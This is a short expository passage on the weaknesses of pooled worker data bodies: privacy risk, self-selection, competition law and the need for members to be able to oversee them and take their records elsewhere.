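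Pooled data bodies share some weaknesses with the companies they monitor. They hold sensitive records that someone could steal or misuse, and removing names from a conversation does not always hide who wrote it. The people who volunteer their data may be those who have had worse experiences than others, as may have been true of the Uber drivers. Self-employed workers who agree on a minimum price can break competition law in some countries. The body could become another large organisation that people have to deal with individually, so its members need the power to see what it does with their data, replace its managers and take their records elsewhere.
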